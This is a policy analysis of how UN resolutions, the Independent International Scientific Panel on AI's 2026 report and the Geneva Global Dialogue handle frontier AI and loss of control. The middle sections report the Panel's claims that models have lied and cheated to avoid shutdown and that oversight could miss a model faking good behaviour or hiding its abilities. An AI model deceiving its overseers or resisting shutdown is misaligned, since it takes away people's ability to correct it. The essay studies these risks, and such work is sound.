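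The UN's division of the subject between committees probably matters more than the consensus rule. The First Committee discusses weapons and the Second Committee discusses development, and their AI texts largely reflect this. Escalation and control over force appear in the First Committee's texts, and technology transfer and digital divides in the Second Committee's. States were planning this split by July 2024, when the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the time that some countries were considering a separate text on military AI and that China broadly supported the idea.

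The civilian resolutions exclude military AI, and the military resolution, 79/239, "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". Military AI is divided further, because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report with a specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own talks in Geneva. Every use of AI falls under at least one of these processes, but a general-purpose model that its developer cannot control falls under several, so a delegate in any one of them can say that another should deal with the problem.

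The division between committees helps explain why "control" appears in the military texts and not in the civilian ones. But committee boundaries did not prevent anyone from using the word. The American resolution of 2024 and the 2025 resolution on the scientific panel both went straight to the plenary, where no committee's remit restricted the drafters. The division also cannot explain the absence of "frontier AI" and "AGI". Those terms would be as relevant to an army buying a general-purpose model as to a ministry, and the military resolution of 2024 lacks them too.

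## Whether the general wording limits what UN bodies can discuss

No negotiated UN text on civilian AI mentions loss of control, but a body created by one of those texts has written about it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The report's title repeats the mandate's phrase "opportunities, risks and impacts", and its text uses "loss of control" five times and "frontier", meaning the most capable models, about 22 times. The general wording evidently did not stop the Panel's 40 experts from discussing the subject. It is harder to establish whether governments then took it up, and the best evidence comes from two UN meetings that summer.

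### The vocabulary of the Preliminary Report

The counts below cover the report's text, boxes and captions, but not its contents page or references.

| Term | Uses | How the Panel uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Dozens | What AI systems can do, and how fast this is changing |
| Frontier (AI) | About 22 | The "most capable" models |
| General-purpose (AI) | About 12 | Systems that can do a wide variety of tasks; the report's main topic |
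| Human oversight | 9 | Usually as something that is shrinking or hard to measure |
| Loss of control | 5 | A risk that grows with the autonomy of AI agents; no definition |
| Catastrophic | 2 | Possible outcomes if safeguards lag behind |
| AGI (spelled out) | 1 | A name that people sometimes use for AI |
| Superintelligence | 1 | The same |
| Existential | 0 | |

Many of the Panel's references to frontier AI are about who owns it. One section is titled "Only a handful of actors have trained frontier artificial intelligence models", and the Panel warns that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess such models. Developing countries have made the same complaint for years without using the word "frontier", so the term can support their case as well as that of safety researchers. The Panel also uses "frontier" once in the UN's older sense, when it mentions "other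 frontier technologies" such as quantum computing.

The Panel barely discusses AGI. It mentions the term in a sentence on how the meaning of "AI" has shifted over time, from symbolic AI to "sometimes even artificial general intelligence or superintelligence", and does not assess whether or when anyone might build it. The Panel does cover part of the idea in other words, as it expects self-improving agents in the long term and notes that it is harder to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans".

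The zero draft of the Panel's mandate included the word "capabilities". Negotiators dropped it, but the Panel still assesses AI capabilities. The first finding in its report is that they are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and the Panel supports this with test results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel claims a mandate to assess the "state, risks and capabilities of AI", though it gives the adopted wording correctly at the back of the report. Dropping the word seems to have had no effect on this report. A government that disliked the emphasis on capabilities could still point out that the resolution doesn't mention them.

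### How much the Panel says about control

The longest passage on loss of control is a paragraph of about 80 words in a section on AI agents. The Panel argues that the risk grows "significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that present oversight would miss a model that fakes good behaviour or hides what it can do. On the same page, a box on teaching AI literacy is twice as long. Including the passages on deception, testing and oversight, loss of control takes up perhaps two of the report's 39 pages of text. The report also has a long box on the misuse of frontier models for cyberattacks, with named software flaws and success rates.

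The Panel says the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and its first example is malicious use by novices. It is more definite about the present, stating that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". It gives no probability or date for a loss of control and does not discuss human extinction. It also does not choose among the competing definitions of loss of control, so a reader can't tell whether one misbehaving agent would count.

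The cited evidence is weaker than the claims. The 80-word paragraph has no references. The Panel cites a May 2024 survey of AI deception for its statement that models have lied and cheated to avoid shutdown, but the survey predates the best-known experiments on the subject. It cites *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from 2015, for its statement that methods of retaining control remain underdeveloped. That paper shows that researchers have long known about the problem, but it can't show how well current methods work. The Panel also relies heavily on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a chapter on loss of control.

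The mandate allows the Panel to use any existing research, so it does not explain this. Haste is a better explanation, since the members first met in March and, according to their co-chair Maria Ressa, wrote the report in about a month and a half. They also divided the work among seven groups that they chose themselves, none specifically on advanced AI. Alignment and loss of control fell mainly to a group that also had to cover cybersecurity, energy use and electronic waste.

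Two omissions are harder to explain by haste. The report ends with seven examples of areas where the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, including jobs, supply chains and the environment, but not loss of control. The Panel also did not include it in its list of subjects for future briefs, though the list was not meant to be complete and the Panel published a brief on loss of control in September.

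The Panel also quotes the Global Digital Compact selectively. It includes the statement that emerging technologies "are creating new possibilities" but omits the rest of the sentence, in which states recognise new risks for humanity that are not yet fully known. The omitted part is the negotiated wording closest to the Panel's own warning, and quoting it would have helped show that states had already accepted the general point.

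### Which parts of the mandate did limit the Panel

Two other clauses in resolution 79/325 had more effect on the report than the phrase about risks. One limits the Panel to civilian AI. The Panel says it therefore leaves out military AI, autonomous weapons, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military.

The other is the requirement to be "non-prescriptive". At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would make its work "very politicized". Ressa added that this restraint makes the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

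In practice the Panel comes close to giving advice. It writes that agentic AI "demands action", that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting "need to account for" who controls an agent, and that a UN platform for talks with frontier developers is "one promising option". It does not tell any government to license models or stop training them. The clause seems to have prevented specific proposals but allowed fairly strong hints.

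### How the co-chairs presented it

Bengio and Ressa gave loss of control much more prominence when speaking than the Panel does in writing. Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, gave reporters three headlines: the pace of progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". Bengio told them that there were no known technical guarantees that AI will follow our instructions, norms or laws. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), he went further and said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users. UN News used the same phrase in the headline of its preview of the Geneva meeting, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

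Ressa attributed the difference in tone to how the Panel works. Forty scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", she said, so the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is plausible, but it also means the stronger statements are the co-chairs' and not the Panel's. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which may help explain how that report's vocabulary reached a UN document. A panel with other leaders could have used the same mandate to write about something else.

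Unlike diplomats, the members do not work by consensus. Bengio told the General Assembly that any member could record a disagreement at the end of the report, but that nobody could veto the majority view. No member recorded a disagreement. The members include experts from China, India, Russia and the United States, all serving in a personal capacity, so scientists from countries that disagree about AI governance accepted a text that mentions loss of control.

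### What states said in June

Governments had a chance to raise the subject on 19 June 2026, when the two co-chairs briefed the General Assembly before publication. United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is another automatic transcript with obvious mistakes (one speaker refers to 42 Panel members), so it is more reliable for the subjects discussed than for exact words. Four groups of states spoke, then 30 individual states and the Holy See, but not the United States. None of the speakers used the terms "frontier AI", "AGI" or "loss of control" in the transcript.

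A few countries came close to using these terms. Russia asked what steps would ensure human oversight of AI, given the development of "recursive self-improvement". Algeria mentioned expert warnings about systems that are "too powerful and too autonomous", and complained that governments take much longer than companies to act. France urged the Panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. Uganda called the Panel a "critical global early warning system", and Indonesia also referred to its early-warning nature. Negotiators had removed early warnings from the Panel's proposed tasks the year before.

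Most of the other questions were about development. Speakers asked about computing power, languages, jobs, financing and children. The European Union suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors, but not control of AI systems. The floor was open and the agenda did not restrict questions, so the mandate's wording does little to explain why these speakers did not raise control. It seems more likely that diplomats had other priorities or were waiting to read the report.

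India came closest to using the mandate to narrow the Panel's work. It asked for "strict adherence" to the terms states had agreed, and said risks should not become the Panel's sole focus. But it accepted that risks deserve "careful and rigorous examination", and did not ask the Panel to leave out any particular risk. Russia also insisted that the Panel stick to its mandate, but in order to keep the Panel out of military matters.

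States also disagreed about whether the Panel's report should give policy advice. The Group of 77 asked whether it would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones, while India and Switzerland wanted the Panel to stay away from policy. Bengio sided with India. He then spent much of his remaining time on autonomy, telling delegates that companies plan to build AI systems that design their own successors. He said scientists do not yet know how to make sure that AI systems follow human instructions. He admitted that the report covers self-improvement only "very briefly".

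### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days after the report came out. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries.

Secretary-General Guterres used the term "frontier" in his opening speech. He made safety the first of four priorities and called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to evaluate risks, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also warned that institutions built for machines that follow commands are "not ready for machines that decide". But his only detailed proposal under safety was a pledge to protect children from harmful AI products. The Dialogue's chairs, Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, opened by speaking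 about inclusion, balance and benefits for all.

The agenda followed the negotiated texts closely. The United Nations web page on its four thematic discussions cites the matching paragraphs of resolution 79/325. One discussion covered both "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and the compatibility of different countries' rules, and the one on human rights included human oversight. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists the other two themes as AI's wider implications and the divides between countries. Ministers spoke in a segment on "harnessing the benefits of AI for all", according to the programme, and the Panel had an hour to present its report.

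A delegate could still raise loss of control under these headings. In its *CFG submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argued that all of the resolution's themes concern an "ungoverned transfer of autonomy from humans to systems" that are opaque and hard to reverse. This is close to loss of control, and it fits the agenda without any change to the resolution. But the think tank had to make the connection itself, while a delegate who wanted to discuss financing could cite the relevant line. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), for example, South Centre asks for money and measurable progress on the commitments states have already made.

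Afterwards López and Tammsaar reported four "areas of emerging convergence". The co-chairs' summary describes them as AI's promise for development when weighed against its risks, the persistent divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four mentions frontier AI, AGI or loss of control. This shows that the two ambassadors did not hear enough agreement on the subject to list it, though some participants may have raised it.

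Child protection received more attention that summer. Luxembourg and the European Union asked about it in June, Guterres made a pledge on it, and it reached the co-chairs' list. The G7 had made commitments on it only weeks earlier, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The Panel's expert report covered both subjects, but governments asked by name only for child protection. It was also already part of the agreed wording on human rights, which made it easier to place on the agenda.

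Other official meetings have used the frontier terms. In his summary of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the British chair wrote that participants found "misuse, loss of control, and the potential for leaps in capability" particularly pressing, according to the UK government. That summit was about frontier AI and only some countries were invited, but a UN agency has also used this language with a wider audience. In July 2025, a month before states adopted the Panel's mandate, the International Telecommunication Union held its own AI governance meeting with frontier risks on the agenda, as Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* reports. Brian Tse, a speaker there, listed loss of control among four main risks, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025).

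These cases suggest that general wording allows a UN meeting to discuss frontier risk, but someone has to choose to put it on the agenda. If organisers build a programme from resolution 79/325 alone, its sessions will cover capacity, rights and compatibility.

### What each kind of document commits states to

The Panel's report discusses loss of control, but governments have not agreed to its contents. The Panel states that the report does not represent the views of the UN or any government. The table compares the main kinds of document.

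| Document | Who settles the wording | Frontier safety terms so far |
|---|---|---|
| Panel report | The experts, by broad agreement | Frontier AI and loss of control; AGI once |
| Speech by the Secretary-General | The Secretary-General | "Frontier systems" |
| Co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue | Two ambassadors | None in the areas of convergence |
| "Common understandings", due in 2027 | Participants in the consultations, who must agree | Not yet negotiated |
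| General Assembly resolution | States, by consensus or vote | None on civilian AI |

The first three can still influence states. Guterres told reporters in July that "we can no longer say we did not know", and an expert report does make ignorance a weak excuse. But a later drafter can't treat the Panel's words as agreed language.

### How an expert's term could enter a negotiated text

The Panel cannot propose a resolution, so a government or a co-facilitator would have to put the Panel's term in a draft and get it through the negotiations.

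A sponsor no longer has to write a sentence on loss of control from scratch, because it could ask the Assembly to note with concern the Panel's finding that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. A state that objected would have to dispute a finding accepted by experts from every region, possibly including one of its own citizens. It might still weaken the sentence, for example by having the Assembly take note of the report without repeating anything in it, and the missing definition would give it a reasonable argument for doing so. A definition in the Panel's 2027 report would therefore help a sponsor more than another warning would.

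States could also address loss of control indirectly through "human oversight", a phrase they have already accepted. The Panel complains that nobody has turned oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when people can intervene and whether they can reverse what an agent has done. A sponsor could add "measurable" to the phrase and get much of what safety researchers want without using any of their terms.

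Russia's November draft quoted the Dialogue's summary, and other states accused Russia of doing so selectively. The draft shows that a chair's summary can supply language for a negotiated text within a few months. If the summary had listed loss of control among the areas of convergence, any sponsor could have used that reference in the same way.

By early December 2026 no state had publicly put the Panel's language on control into a draft resolution. The next obvious opportunity is the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, which the Panel's next annual report will inform. According to the UN's page on the Dialogue, its co-chairs will be the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who must also find the "common understandings". South Korea told the June briefing that AI governance must be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". The mandate of its AI Safety Institute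 includes loss of control, so its diplomats have colleagues who can explain the term.
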